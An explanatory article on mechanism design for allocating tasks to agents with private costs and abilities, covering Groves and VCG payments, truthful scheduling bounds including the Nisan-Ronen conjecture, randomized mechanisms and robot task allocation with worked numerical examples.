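# Allocating Tasks to Agents with Private Preferences and Abilities

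## The assignment problem and why agents misreport

Economics and computer science both study how to allocate tasks under private information. The people, firms or machines that could do a job know what it would cost them and how likely they are to do it badly, but the person assigning the work does not. If that person knew these facts, they could calculate how to assign the work. Instead, they have to ask agents who have a stake in the outcome.

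Mechanism design, the branch of economics that deals with this problem, studies rules that turn people's reports into decisions when each person reports whatever serves them best. Leonid Hurwicz founded it in 1960 and shared the 2007 economics prize for it with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson. In *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences listed everyday cases such as sellers who exaggerate their costs to get a better price, and employees with generous sickness insurance who call in ill to reduce their workload.

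### The model

A principal assigns tasks to agents. Two tables describe the situation. The first gives the burden each task places on each agent, in money, hours or dislike. The second gives each agent's ability at each task, such as the probability of completing it. Ability matters mainly to the principal, who wants the work done. An agent's type is its row in each table, and only the agent knows it.

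If a completed task is worth *v* to the principal, and an agent would complete it with probability *p* at cost *c*, then giving the task to that agent yields *pv* − *c* in expectation. If all the agents would do all the tasks equally well, ability doesn't affect the choice, so the principal looks for the assignment with the lowest total cost, and welfare is minus that total. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Efficient Allocation of Individuals to Positions*, treated household chores and committee seats as problems of this kind, and noted that a standard algorithm solves them if people's preferences are known and can be weighed against each other.

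Take three agents and three tasks, one task each, with these true costs:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Ben | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Cai | 6 | 5 | 8 |

There are six possible assignments. The one with the lowest total cost gives X to Ana, Z to Ben and Y to Cai, for a total of 2 + 7 + 5 = 14. The second lowest gives Y to Ana, X to Ben and Z to Cai, for a total of 15.

### What a false report gains

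Suppose the principal asks for the costs, picks the assignment with the lowest total reported cost, and pays nobody. Ana and Cai each get the task that costs them least, but Ben gets Z, which costs him 7, when X would cost him only 3. If he reports 10 for Z, the reported total for the best assignment rises to 17 while the runner-up's stays at 15, so the principal chooses the runner-up. Ben's cost falls from 7 to 3, but Ana's rises from 2 to 4 and Cai's from 5 to 8, raising the true total from 14 to 15. Ben could get the same result by overstating his cost for Z as anything above 8, or by understating his cost for X as anything below 2.

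A loss of 1 in 14 is small, but the other agents can misreport too. Ana can win X back by reporting 10 for Y and 15 for Z. Ben can then take it again by reporting 20 for both Y and Z. After a few such rounds, the reports in the principal's table are based on guesses about other people's exaggerations, and the principal would find the assignment with the lowest true total only by luck.

Agents have the opposite incentive when reporting ability. An agent that wants a task, for the pay or the prestige, gains by claiming to be good at it. *Fault tolerant mechanism design* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2008) gives a simple example with one task that agents can attempt at no cost. The principal picks whoever claims the highest chance of success and pays a fixed sum if the task gets done. Every agent then claims to be certain of success, because the claim carries no penalty and improves its chance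 of being chosen. If the work is unwanted, agents gain by claiming to be bad at it instead. Ben's dislike of Z may never show, but whether a task gets done is evidence of ability that the principal can observe and make pay depend on.

People do seem to behave this way. Hylland and Zeckhauser described how Harvard College placed its first-year students in residential houses in 1977. The college drew the students in random order and filled the houses with first choices before it looked at any second choice. A student whose favourite house was popular could do better by listing a less popular second choice first, giving up a small chance at the favourite for a much larger chance at the second choice. Administrators believed that many students did this, but nobody had the students' true rankings to check.

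### Groves payments

In *Incentives in Teams* (1973), Groves asked how the head of a conglomerate could set divisional managers' pay so that they would pass on accurate information. In task assignment, the resulting Groves payment gives each agent a constant minus the costs that the other agents report for their assigned tasks.

Ben receives his constant, *K*, minus the others' costs. If he tells the truth, he gets Z and the others' costs are 2 + 5 = 7, so he receives *K* − 7. After his own cost of 7, he is left with *K* − 14. If he reports 10 for Z, he gets X and the others' costs are 4 + 8 = 12, so he receives *K* − 12. After his own cost of 3, he is left with *K* − 15. The lie still gets him the easier task, but it reduces his payment by the 5 it adds to Ana and Cai's costs. He ends up worse off by 1, the same amount the lie adds to the total cost.

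To prove this in general, let *c*(*a*) be an agent's true cost under assignment *a*, and let *R*(*a*) be the sum of the others' reported costs. With a Groves payment the agent's payoff is *K* − *R*(*a*) − *c*(*a*), so the agent wants the assignment that minimises *R*(*a*) + *c*(*a*). The principal chooses the assignment that minimises *R*(*a*) plus the agent's reported cost. If the agent reports truthfully, the principal minimises the same sum as the agent, so no other report can give the agent a higher payoff. The proof holds even if the other agents misreport, and *K* may depend on their reports as long as it does not depend on the agent's own.

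A mechanism that picks the welfare-maximising assignment on the basis of the reports and uses Groves payments is a VCG mechanism, after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. The usual choice of constant follows an idea of Clarke's. As Nisan explains in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, the version for costs sets *K* to what the work would cost if the agent were not there. Suppose an outside contractor will do any of the three tasks for 10. Without Ben the best plan is Ana on X, Cai on Y and the contractor on Z, at 17, so Ben's constant is 17. That fixes what he would receive for each task:

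| Ben does | Others' lowest cost | Payment to Ben | Ben's true cost | Ben's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 12 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Y | 10 | 7 | 8 | −1 |
| Z | 7 | 10 | 7 | 3 |

Ana's and Cai's reports determine every price Ben faces. Ben's own report only selects an outcome, and an honest report selects the one that suits him best at those prices. Nisan proves that every truthful mechanism with payments has this form, whatever its purpose. Given the others' reports, each outcome has a price the agent cannot influence, and the agent gets the outcome it likes best at those prices.

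The same calculation gives Ana 6 for X and Cai 8 for Y. In this example the payments also make the assignment envy-free, meaning that no agent prefers another agent's bundle to its own. Without payments, no assignment of these tasks is envy-free, because X is the cheapest task for both Ana and Ben and only one of them can have it. With payments of 6, 10 and 8, swapping with Ana would leave Ben's gain at 3 (6 − 3), and neither Ana nor Cai would gain by swapping.

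### Where the payments fall short

Those payments add up to 24, for work that costs the agents 14. Part of the reason is the participation constraint, the condition that no agent ends up worse off than with its outside option. If Ben can walk away and get zero, a constant of 10 is too low, since it would leave him at −4. If his cost for every task might be as high as 10, the constant must be at least 17 to keep him from losing, whatever his type. Nisan shows that, as long as the possible types form a connected range, only Groves payments make cost-minimising assignment truthful, so only the constant can be adjusted.

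A principal who can compel agents to take part can drop the participation constraint. Porter, Shoham and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Fair imposition*, studied a principal who can impose both work and payments but will not run a deficit, and who wants to spread the burden evenly. Their analysis can be applied to task Z on its own, which costs Ben 7, Cai 8 and Ana 9. If Ben does Z and the other two each pay him a third of his cost, everyone loses 2.33, but Ben can gain by claiming a cost just under 8. Porter and colleagues proved that no truthful mechanism without a deficit can limit every agent's loss to the second-lowest cost divided by the number of agents, here 8/3. They also found one that limits it to the third-lowest cost divided by that number, here 3. Under this mechanism, Ben receives 5 and so loses 2, Cai pays 3, Ana pays 2.67, and the principal keeps the remaining 0.67. Cai pays more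 than Ana despite being better at the job, and they proved that their requirements make some such penalty on competence unavoidable. Returning the surplus to the agents is not a general remedy. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), sharing out what such mechanisms collect destroys the incentive to tell the truth.

Payments are often ruled out entirely. Hylland and Zeckhauser assumed that society will not let well-off students buy their way into better dormitories. Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025), in *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors*, give food banks, volunteer matching and shared computers in non-profit organisations as examples. Without payments, impossibility results limit what any one-off mechanism can achieve, so principals turn to other tools, such as audits, which are costly checks on whether a report was true.

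The proof also assumed that the principal finds the exact optimum. Suppose it instead uses a shortcut, taking the tasks in the order Z, Y, X and giving each to the remaining agent who reports the lowest cost for it. If all the agents report truthfully, Ben gets Z, Ana gets Y and Cai gets X, for a total cost of 17. With Groves payments based on this result, each agent's payoff is its constant minus 17. Ana can do better by lying. If she reports a cost of 6 for Y, that task goes to Cai and Ana gets X. The total cost drops to 14, so her payoff rises by 3.

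That lie does some good. Nisan and Ronen (2007), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, observe that agents in such mechanisms misreport only to help the algorithm. But each agent has to guess what help is needed. In their example, an auctioneer sells an item to the second-highest bidder at the third-highest bid. Alice, who values the item at $2 million, wants to bid below Bob, who values it at $1.7 million. Bob then wants to bid lower still, and Carol, who values it at $1 million, may win. Nisan and Ronen also proved that, for problems of allocating tasks at the lowest cost, any truthful but suboptimal mechanism of this type gives results arbitrarily far from the optimum on some inputs.

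The standard measure of such shortfalls is the approximation ratio, the worst-case ratio between what a mechanism achieves and the optimum. On the costs above, the shortcut's total is 17/14, or about 1.21, times the optimum. If Cai's cost for X rises from 6 to 600, the shortcut still gives Cai that task, for a total of 611, while the optimum remains 14. Since that cost can rise without limit, the shortcut has no finite approximation ratio. The ratio hardly matters when each agent takes one task, because fast exact algorithms exist, but it begins to matter when agents take bundles of tasks or the tasks interact.

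Other assumptions are easier to overlook. Groves payments align an agent's interests only with total cost, so a principal who cares about something else, such as when the last job finishes, needs a different mechanism. Each agent must also know its own costs without needing the others' information. If Ben's cost for a repair depends on damage that only Ana has seen, most of the standard results no longer hold. Finally, the agents must not collude. With fixed constants, Ben could report 0 for Z instead of 7. He would still get Z and the same pay, but Ana's payment would go up by 7, and she could give him 3 in return. *Eliciting Preferences to Assign Positions and Compensation* shows that essentially the only rules that withstand bribes between agents are those whose outcome is the same whatever anyone reports.

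### Degrees of truthfulness and the revelation principle

Everything so far used the strictest standard of truthfulness. A mechanism is truthful, or strategy-proof, if no agent can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Ben therefore doesn't need to guess what Ana or Cai will report to know that he can't gain by lying.

Mechanisms that use a lottery often meet a weaker standard called truthfulness in expectation, which means that no agent can improve its *expected* outcome by misreporting. An agent may still regret reporting truthfully after the draw, and a risk-averse agent may prefer a lie that makes its outcome less variable.

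Bayesian incentive compatibility is weaker still. It requires only that truth-telling be best for each agent on average over the other agents' types, if they too tell the truth. Ben now needs beliefs about Ana and Cai, and the theory normally assumes that everyone, including the principal, shares the same beliefs. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed in 1979 that a mechanism of this kind can achieve the efficient outcome and balance its budget exactly, which Groves payments generally cannot do. But their mechanism violates the participation constraint, because some agents would rather stay out once they know their own type.

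Theorists ask agents for their types directly because of the revelation principle. Any outcome that agents reach in equilibrium under some mechanism, even one with bidding, bargaining or several rounds of offers, is also the outcome of a mechanism in which they report their types and have no reason to lie.

Suppose two contractors bid for one job, and the lower bidder wins and is paid its bid. If each cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, then in equilibrium each contractor bids halfway between its cost and 1, so a contractor with a cost of 0.4 bids 0.7. Now suppose the principal instead asks the contractors for their costs and calculates these bids for them. If the contractor with a cost of 0.4 reports 0.5, it in effect bids 0.75. It can't gain by doing this, because 0.7 is already its equilibrium bid. The general proof uses the same argument without specific numbers.

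The principle assumes that the principal will stick to the announced rule. A contractor would not report 0.4 if it expected that report to bring an offer of 0.41. In the Bayesian case, the principal must also know how the types are distributed, since the halfway formula holds only for costs spread evenly between 0 and 1. Dai and colleagues point out that without this knowledge, no single mechanism can ensure honest reports across all possible distributions, even though a suitable one exists for each. The principle guarantees that a truthful equilibrium exists, but the same mechanism may also have worse equilibria. Maskin's work in the 1970s was the first to resolve this problem in general.

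Real agents may not recognise that honesty is in their interest. *Strategic Behavior in a Strategy Proof Environment* examined rankings that applicants submitted in 2014 and 2015 to a matching system in which telling the truth was every applicant's best strategy. Some programmes offered the same place with and without funding, so an applicant who ranked the unfunded version above the funded one, or listed only the unfunded one, was clearly misreporting. Of the 704 rankings in which such a mistake could show up, 137 (19.5%) contained one. The applicants were well educated, the stakes were high, and the organisers had told them that honesty was their best strategy.

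## Computing jobs on machines with private speeds

Groves payments suit a principal who wants the lowest total cost. Someone who spreads computing jobs over other people's machines usually cares more about the makespan, the time when the last machine finishes. Nisan and Ronen (2001) asked in *Algorithmic Mechanism Design* how close a truthful mechanism can come to the shortest possible makespan. They had the internet in mind, where spare computing power belongs to strangers who have no reason to follow a scheduler's instructions.

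The model has *n* machines, each with its own owner, and any number of jobs. A machine can take several jobs and runs them one after another. Only its owner knows how long it needs for each job. The owner's payoff is the payment it receives minus the hours its machine works. The times need not follow any pattern, so one machine may be quick at video and slow at databases while another is the opposite. Computer scientists call such machines unrelated.

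### One auction per job

The VCG mechanism minimises the total hours worked. Since a machine may take any number of jobs, the principal can do this by giving each job to the machine that reports the shortest time for it. Without that machine, the job would have taken the second-shortest reported time, so the principal pays the machine that amount. In effect, the principal holds a separate second-price auction for each job.

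Suppose there are ten jobs and ten machines. The first machine needs 0.99 hours per job, and the other nine need 1 hour per job. VCG gives all ten jobs to the first machine, which finishes after 9.9 hours, and pays its owner 10. Giving each machine one job would finish everything in an hour and take 9.99 hours of work in total, only 0.09 hours more than the VCG schedule.

With *n* machines and *n* jobs, VCG's makespan on the same instance is close to *n* times the optimum. On any instance, it is at most *n* times the optimum. In the optimal schedule, each machine works no longer than the optimal makespan, so the total work is at most *n* times that makespan. VCG's total work is no higher, and its makespan is at most that total, even if one machine does all the work.

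### What truthfulness demands of a schedule

The principal could instead compute the schedule with the shortest makespan and look for payments that lead the owners to report their speeds honestly. For most scheduling rules no such payments exist, and we can test whether they do without considering the payments themselves.

Hold the other owners' reports fixed. As Nisan showed, a truthful mechanism then offers an owner a price *p*(*S*) for each bundle of jobs *S*, and the owner's own report cannot change these prices. Suppose an owner with times *t* gets bundle *S*, and would get *S′* if its times were *t′*. Write *t*(*S*) for the hours that bundle *S* takes at times *t*. Neither type may gain by posing as the other, so:

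*p*(*S*) − *t*(*S*) ≥ *p*(*S′*) − *t*(*S′*)

*p*(*S′*) − *t′*(*S′*) ≥ *p*(*S*) − *t′*(*S*)

Adding the two lines cancels the prices and leaves

*t′*(*S′*) − *t*(*S′*) ≤ *t′*(*S*) − *t*(*S*).

When an owner's times change, the changes must add up to no more over its new bundle than over its old one, a condition called weak monotonicity. For a single job, it means that a machine cannot win the job by reporting a longer time. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács (2023), in *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture*, note that the converse also holds in this scheduling problem, so any rule that satisfies the condition has payments that make it truthful.

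Most of what follows relies on one consequence of the inequality. If an owner's times fall on every job it has and rise on every job it doesn't have, its bundle must stay the same. Dropping a job whose time fell, or adding one whose time rose, would raise the sum over the new bundle relative to the old one, which the inequality rules out.

### The lower bound of 2

Nisan and Ronen used this to show that no truthful deterministic mechanism can guarantee a ratio below 2, even with two machines. Suppose there are three jobs and two machines, A and B, and each job takes 1 hour on either machine. One machine, say B, must get at least two of the jobs.

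Suppose first that B gets exactly two jobs. If A's time on its own job falls to 0.01 hours and its times on B's jobs rise to 1.01, A's bundle must stay the same, so B still has two jobs and finishes after 2 hours. Moving one of them to A would let both machines finish within 1.02 hours, so the current allocation takes about 1.96 times as long as the best one.

Now suppose B gets all three jobs, and we then lower its time to 0.01 hours on one job and 0.99 hours on each of the other two. B must still get all three, so it finishes after 1.99 hours. If A took one of the two longer jobs, both machines would finish after exactly 1 hour, so the ratio is 1.99. Smaller adjustments bring both ratios as close to 2 as we like. VCG guarantees a ratio of at most 2 for two machines, so the lower bound of 2 is tight in that case.

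The argument does not extend to three machines, because monotonicity fixes only the bundle of the machine whose times changed, and the other two may swap jobs between themselves. Nisan and Ronen nevertheless conjectured that VCG's ratio of *n* is the best possible for any number of machines. They proved it for mechanisms in which the price of a bundle is the sum of separate prices for its jobs, and for those in which the price depends only on the other machines' times for the jobs in the bundle. Ashlagi, Dobzinski and Lavi later proved it for mechanisms that treat all machines alike.

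For general mechanisms, the lower bound rose slowly, from 2 to 2.41 and then to 2.61, where it stayed for over a decade. *A New Lower Bound for Deterministic Truthful Scheduling* (Giannakopoulos, Hammerl and Poças, 2020) raised it to 2.75, and Dobzinski and Shaulker raised it to 3. Under all these bounds, some mechanism might still stay within a small constant factor of the optimum for any number of machines. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács (2020) ruled that out in *On the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* with a bound of 1 + √(*n* − 1), which exceeds 3 when there are more than five machines. They proved the full conjecture three years later.

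### How the 2023 proof works

The proof uses instances that form a network. Each machine is a point, and each job is a line joining the only two machines that can do it in a reasonable time. The other machines would take so long that a mechanism with a ratio of *n* or less could never give them the job. If the machine at one end of a line loses the job, the machine at the other end must get it, so the swaps that blocked the three-machine argument cannot happen.

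Christodoulou and colleagues start with an enormous number of lines between every pair of machines, where each line is a job. One of the two machines can do the job in zero time, so the optimal finishing time for all the jobs is zero. It stays small when they change the times of a few jobs in the proof.

Suppose a job can go to machine *i* or machine *j*, and *j* would take time *z* to do it. By monotonicity, there is a threshold such that *i* gets the job if its own time is below it and loses the job if its time is above it. Under VCG the threshold is *z*. To protect *i* from overload, a mechanism might give it the job only when its time is less than half of *j*'s, which lowers *i*'s threshold to *z*/2. But *j* then gets the job whenever its time is less than twice *i*'s, so *j*'s threshold when *i*'s time is *z* is 2*z*, and the average of the two thresholds rises above *z*. In general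 the two thresholds are inverse functions of each other, and Young's inequality shows that they cannot both be low when averaged over a range of values of *z*. Averaging over all pairs of machines as well shows that, for some machine and some value of *z*, the machine's thresholds against the *n* − 1 others add up to at least (*n* − 1)*z*, up to an arbitrarily small error.

The proof makes that machine the centre of a star. It selects one job between the centre and each other machine, which would take the other machine time *z* and the centre no time. It then raises the centre's times to just below the thresholds. If the centre still gets all these jobs, it works for about (*n* − 1)*z* hours, although the other machines could have done one job each in *z* hours.

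Most of the difficulty lies in proving that this condition holds. Each threshold describes what happens when the centre's time for one job rises while its times for the others stay at zero. When they all rise together, the mechanism might take some jobs away from the centre. With two selected jobs, the pairs of times at which the centre keeps both form a region in the plane. The proof requires this region to be a full rectangle, but a mechanism could cut off the corner where both times are high. The longest part of the proof, the Box Theorem, shows that if there are enough parallel jobs to choose from, some selection has its corner intact. It uses induction on the number of machines around the centre and a known classification of truthful rules for two machines and two jobs.

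The last step adds a job that only the centre can do, which takes *z* hours. The centre now works for about *nz* hours while the optimum is still about *z*, so the ratio can be made arbitrarily close to *n*. Under VCG with ten machines and *z* = 1, the centre does nine jobs that take just under an hour each, plus the added job, which takes an hour. This is almost the same overload as in the ten-job example.

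The bound applies even to a principal with unlimited computing power, because the proof does not depend on running time. If the owners' times were public, such a principal could find the optimal schedule at once. Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard, but with public times an algorithm by Lenstra, Shmoys and Tardos quickly finds a schedule with at most twice the optimal makespan. With a hundred machines, the best guarantee is a factor of 2 for a fast algorithm that knows the times, compared with a factor of 100 for any deterministic truthful mechanism that has to ask for them.

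These guarantees are for the worst case, and the instances in the proof are contrived. *Universally truthful mechanisms for scheduling* (Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways to avoid the bound. If the times are random, with suitable independence and symmetry across machines, VCG's ratio grows only about as fast as log *n* / log log *n*. If every time is one of the same two known values, a truthful mechanism by Lavi and Swamy stays within twice the optimum, though no truthful mechanism can guarantee a ratio below 1.1. If the principal has a prediction of all the times, a mechanism by Balkanski, Gkatzelis and Tan stays within a constant factor of the optimum when the prediction is accurate, and within a factor proportional to *n* when it is wrong.

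### Machines that differ only in speed

The loss nearly disappears if each machine has a single private speed. Suppose job sizes are public, and a machine that is twice as fast as another at one job is twice as fast at all of them. Such machines are called related. An owner's type is then one number, the hours its machine needs per unit of work. Monotonicity now means that speeding up a machine never reduces the work assigned to it (Epstein, Levin and van Stee, 2012, *A unified approach to truthful scheduling on related machines*).

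Archer and Tardos showed that the optimal schedule can meet this requirement. Suppose a machine slows down and the optimal schedule then gives it more work. The old schedule gives this machine less work, so at the slower speed the new schedule can finish as early as the old one only if another machine finishes last in the old schedule. That other machine finished at the same time before the slowdown. A little algebra shows that both schedules must have been optimal at both speeds. The principal can rule this case out by always breaking ties in the same order.

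For example, take jobs of sizes 2 and 1 and a machine B that needs 1 hour per unit. The optimal schedule gives machine A work according to its reported hours per unit:

| A's reported hours per unit | Work A gets | Total payment to A |
|---|---|---|
| below 1/3 | 3 units | 4.33 |
| 1/3 to 1 | 2 units | 4 |
| 1 to 3 | 1 unit | 3 |
| above 3 | none | 0 |

For each unit of work, A is paid the highest report at which it would still get that unit, which is 3 for the first, 1 for the second and 1/3 for the third. If A truly needs 0.8 hours per unit, an honest report brings it 2 units and a profit of 4 − 1.6 = 2.4. Claiming to need 1.2 hours would reduce the profit to 2.2, and claiming 0.3 would reduce it to 1.93. With the honest report, the makespan is 1.6 hours, the shortest possible.

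Computing the optimal schedule can take exponential time, so a practical mechanism needs a faster rule that is still monotone. Rounding and other standard shortcuts can easily break monotonicity by giving a machine less work after it speeds up. For years the best fast deterministic mechanism had an approximation ratio of 2.8. *A deterministic truthful PTAS for scheduling related machines* (Christodoulou and Kovács, 2009) then gave a polynomial-time mechanism that comes within any chosen percentage of the optimum. This matches the best algorithms for public speeds, so requiring truthfulness on related machines adds essentially nothing to the makespan.

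The two models differ in how many ways an owner can lie. With a single speed, an owner can only claim to be faster or slower on every job, and one threshold per unit of work is enough to handle that. With unrelated machines, an owner can misreport its speed on one job to change how another is assigned.

### Lotteries and divisible jobs

A principal with unrelated machines can also do better by using a lottery. For two machines, Nisan and Ronen's mechanism flips a coin for each job to decide which machine to favour. The favoured machine gets the job unless its reported time is more than 4/3 of the other's. If it gets the job, its owner is paid 4/3 of the other machine's reported time. Otherwise, the other owner is paid 3/4 of the favoured machine's reported time. Each owner's payment depends on the other's report, so honesty is best even for an owner who has seen the coins, a property called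 universal truthfulness. The expected makespan is at most 7/4 of the optimum, which is better than the deterministic limit of 2.

The principal can do even better if it can split jobs. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács divided each job among the machines in inverse proportion to the square of their times. A machine that needs 1 hour for a job gets four times the share of one that needs 2 hours. In the ten-machine example, every machine gets about a tenth of each job and they all finish after about an hour. The worst-case ratio is (*n* + 1)/2, or 5.5 for ten machines. Lu and Yu then assigned each whole job at random, using similar shares as the probabilities, which gave a mechanism that is truthful in expectation with a ratio of (*n* + 5)/2.

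For a long time, nobody knew whether randomized mechanisms could do far better than this. The best lower bound was 2 − 1/*n*, which did not rule out a mechanism that always stayed within twice the optimum. In September 2026, Anastasiadis and colleagues showed that for universally truthful mechanisms built from a discrete set of deterministic ones, the ratio is at least about 0.085(*n* − 1). In November, three papers proved a bound of (*n* + 1)/2 for every mechanism that is truthful in expectation: *Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling* (Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2026); *Sharp Bounds for Truthful-in-Expectation Scheduling* (Li, 2026); and *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling* (Wang, Xu and Zhang, 2026).

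| | Lower bound before September 2026 | Best mechanism before September 2026 | Best possible ratio now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisible jobs | 2 − 1/*n* | (*n* + 1)/2 | exactly (*n* + 1)/2 |
| Truthful in expectation | 2 − 1/*n* | (*n* + 5)/2 | exactly (*n* + 1)/2 for seven or more machines |
| Universally truthful | 2 − 1/*n* | about 0.837*n* | *n*/2, plus a term that grows more slowly than *n* |

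Li explains the bound with another star. The centre shares one job with each of the *n* − 1 other machines, and each shared job takes an hour on either machine. The centre also has a one-hour job that only it can do. The optimal schedule gives every shared job to the outer machine and finishes in 1 hour. A mechanism that treats machines alike would have to assign a single shared job, on its own, to each of its two machines with probability 1/2. If those probabilities stay the same when all the jobs arrive together, the centre's expected working time is 1 + (*n* − 1)/2 = (*n* + 1)/2 hours.

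However, a mechanism that uses the times for every job in the star could identify the machine at the centre and steer jobs away from it. The hard part of each proof is to show that truthfulness prevents this. Li shows that any truthful mechanism with a finite ratio yields a rule with the same guarantee in which the probabilities of assigning a job to each machine depend only on the times for that job. Anastasiadis and colleagues and Wang and colleagues add jobs that some machine can do in zero time, and average the mechanism's decisions over different sets of added jobs. In Wang and colleagues' version, one job's allocation may still depend on the others, but only through groups of fewer than *n* jobs, which is not enough to steer the necessary jobs away from the centre.

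AI did much of this work. ChatGPT discovered Li's main proof, and GPT-6 Astra helped Wang and colleagues with their proofs. Anastasiadis and colleagues wrote their September paper without AI but reached the stronger November result through long discussions with AI models, mainly ChatGPT 6.

Li also found mechanisms that match the bound. For seven or more machines, the principal assigns each job to a machine at random, with probabilities that favour the faster ones. Independent draws would sometimes put many jobs on one machine, so Li correlates them to spread the load. The best possible ratio is about 1.506 for two machines and 2 for three. For four, five and six machines, a small gap remains between the upper and lower bounds. With four machines, the best ratio lies between 2.5 and 3. For large *n*, a lottery halves the worst-case loss, but it still grows in proportion to the number of machines.

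### Paying after the work is done

All these bounds assume that the principal bases payments on reports alone. But the principal may be able to see how long the jobs actually take, and Nisan and Ronen showed that this information is enough to reach the optimal makespan. In their compensation-and-bonus mechanism, the owners report their times, the principal computes the best schedule, the machines run the jobs, and the principal then pays the owners. An owner can slow its machine down but cannot make it run faster than its true times allow.

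Each payment has two parts. The compensation equals the hours the machine actually worked, which cancels the owner's cost. The bonus is minus the makespan, calculated from this machine's actual times and the other machines' reported times. The owner is left with only the bonus, so it wants the same short makespan as the principal. This applies the idea behind Groves payments to the makespan instead of total cost. The principal must observe the actual hours, because compensation based on reported hours would reward owners for exaggerating them.

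Nisan and Ronen give an example with two machines and three jobs:

| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 10 | 30 | 45 |
| Machine 2 | 100 | 60 | 100 |

The best schedule gives jobs 1 and 3 to machine 1 and job 2 to machine 2. The makespan is 60, so each bonus is −60. If machine 1's owner tries to avoid job 3 by reporting 200 for it, the job goes to machine 2, the makespan becomes 100 and the bonus falls to −100. If the owner tries to win job 2 by reporting 4 for it, machine 1 gets all three jobs and takes 85 hours, for a bonus of −85. If the owner deliberately runs machine 1 slowly, so that its two jobs take 100 hours instead of 55, the bonus falls to −100.

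Owners would refuse to take part if their bonuses were negative. To satisfy the participation constraint, Nisan and Ronen add to each owner's bonus the best makespan the principal could have achieved without that owner's machine, which the owner's report cannot affect. This makespan is 260 hours without machine 1 and 85 hours without machine 2, so the bonuses become 200 and 25. The principal pays 340 in total, including compensation for 115 hours of work. VCG would give all three jobs to machine 1, pay its owner 260 and finish after 85 hours.

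The bonuses can be much smaller, though. Since compensation already covers the work, dividing every bonus by 100 leaves each owner's best choice unchanged and cuts the total payment to 117.25. Nisan and Ronen prove that the principal can keep the sum of the bonuses below any positive amount. But an owner then loses very little by lying. With the bonuses divided by 100, machine 1's owner would lose only 0.4 by lying to get rid of job 3, which would delay the whole batch by 40 hours.

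The principal must also find the exact optimum. If the principal uses an approximate algorithm, some owner can gain by misreporting to steer it towards a better schedule, as happens with VCG. Nisan and Ronen avoided this problem for cases where the number of machines is fixed and all times lie within known limits. The principal rounds the times up to multiples of a small unit, finds the best schedule for the rounded times, and uses rounded times for the bonuses but exact ones for the compensation. An owner may still misstate its times within the same rounding step but gains nothing by it, and the makespan stays within any chosen percentage of the optimum.

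## Robot teams and the computing cost of assignment

Nisan and Ronen's bonuses, like Groves payments, work only if the principal can find the best assignment. Robot teams show how hard that is when no agent lies. Each robot has information the others lack, such as its position and remaining battery charge. But Koenig, Tovey and colleagues (2006) point out in *The Power of Sequential Single-Item Auctions for Agent Coordination* that one designer usually controls both the auction and the robots' preferences, so strategic misreporting doesn't arise.

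Many robot auctions follow the pattern that Smith (1980) set out in *The Contract Net Protocol*. A computer with a task to hand out, called the manager, broadcasts an announcement that describes the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid should contain and the deadline. Idle computers rank the announcements and bid on one that suits them. The manager awards the contract to the best bidder, which may split the task and become a manager in turn.

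Smith simulated a network that maps vehicle traffic. Its manager nodes could process signals but had no sensors. Each sensor node bid to the nearest manager to keep communication easy. The managers looked for bidders that would cover their area with a good variety of sensors. The protocol lets both sides apply their own criteria, but the designer must decide how to calculate bids and choose winners. It doesn't guarantee that the separate awards add up to a good overall assignment.

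In *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems*, Gerkey and Matarić (2004) classify these problems by whether a robot can do several tasks at once, whether a task can need several robots, and whether the principal assigns tasks only for the present or plans ahead. They score each pairing of a robot and a task by the expected quality of the work minus its cost, and look for the assignment with the highest total score. The easy case has one task per robot, one robot per task and no planning ahead. This is the problem from the opening section with Ana, Ben and Cai.

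### One task per robot

Trying every assignment soon becomes infeasible, since 20 robots and 20 tasks allow more than two quintillion of them. The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, avoids this search. Every assignment uses exactly one entry from each row and each column of the cost table, so subtracting a number from a whole row or column lowers the total of every assignment equally. The algorithm keeps adjusting rows and columns, without letting any entry fall below zero, until it can pick an assignment made up entirely of zeros.

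| | Costs of X, Y, Z | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2, 4, 9 | 0, 2, 4 | 0, 1, 3 |
| Ben | 3, 8, 7 | 0, 5, 1 | 0, 4, 0 |
| Cai | 6, 5, 8 | 1, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 |

Step 1 subtracts each row's smallest entry (2, 3 and 5), and then subtracts 3 from column Z. Ana and Ben now each have only one zero, at X. Step 2 subtracts 1 from both their rows and adds 1 to column X, which keeps their old zeros and gives Ben a new one at Z. Ana can then take X, Ben Z and Cai Y. The net amount subtracted is 2 + 3 + 5 + 3 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 14, which is the cost of this assignment. No assignment can cost less, because no remaining entry is negative.

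The algorithm adds one agent at a time. An efficient implementation takes about *n*² steps per agent, or about *n*³ for a team of *n*, so doubling the team makes the run about eight times as long. On a 700 MHz Pentium III, Gerkey and Matarić solved problems with tens of robots in under a millisecond and those with 300 robots in under a second.

Prices can also determine the assignment. With the opening section's payments of 6 for X, 8 for Y and 10 for Z, no agent prefers another's task. Dimitri Bertsekas's auction algorithm finds such prices through bidding. A central computer needs about *n*² messages to collect all the scores, while an auction sometimes needs fewer than *n*. But the central calculation is usually faster, and Gerkey and Matarić recommended it for teams of up to about 200 robots.

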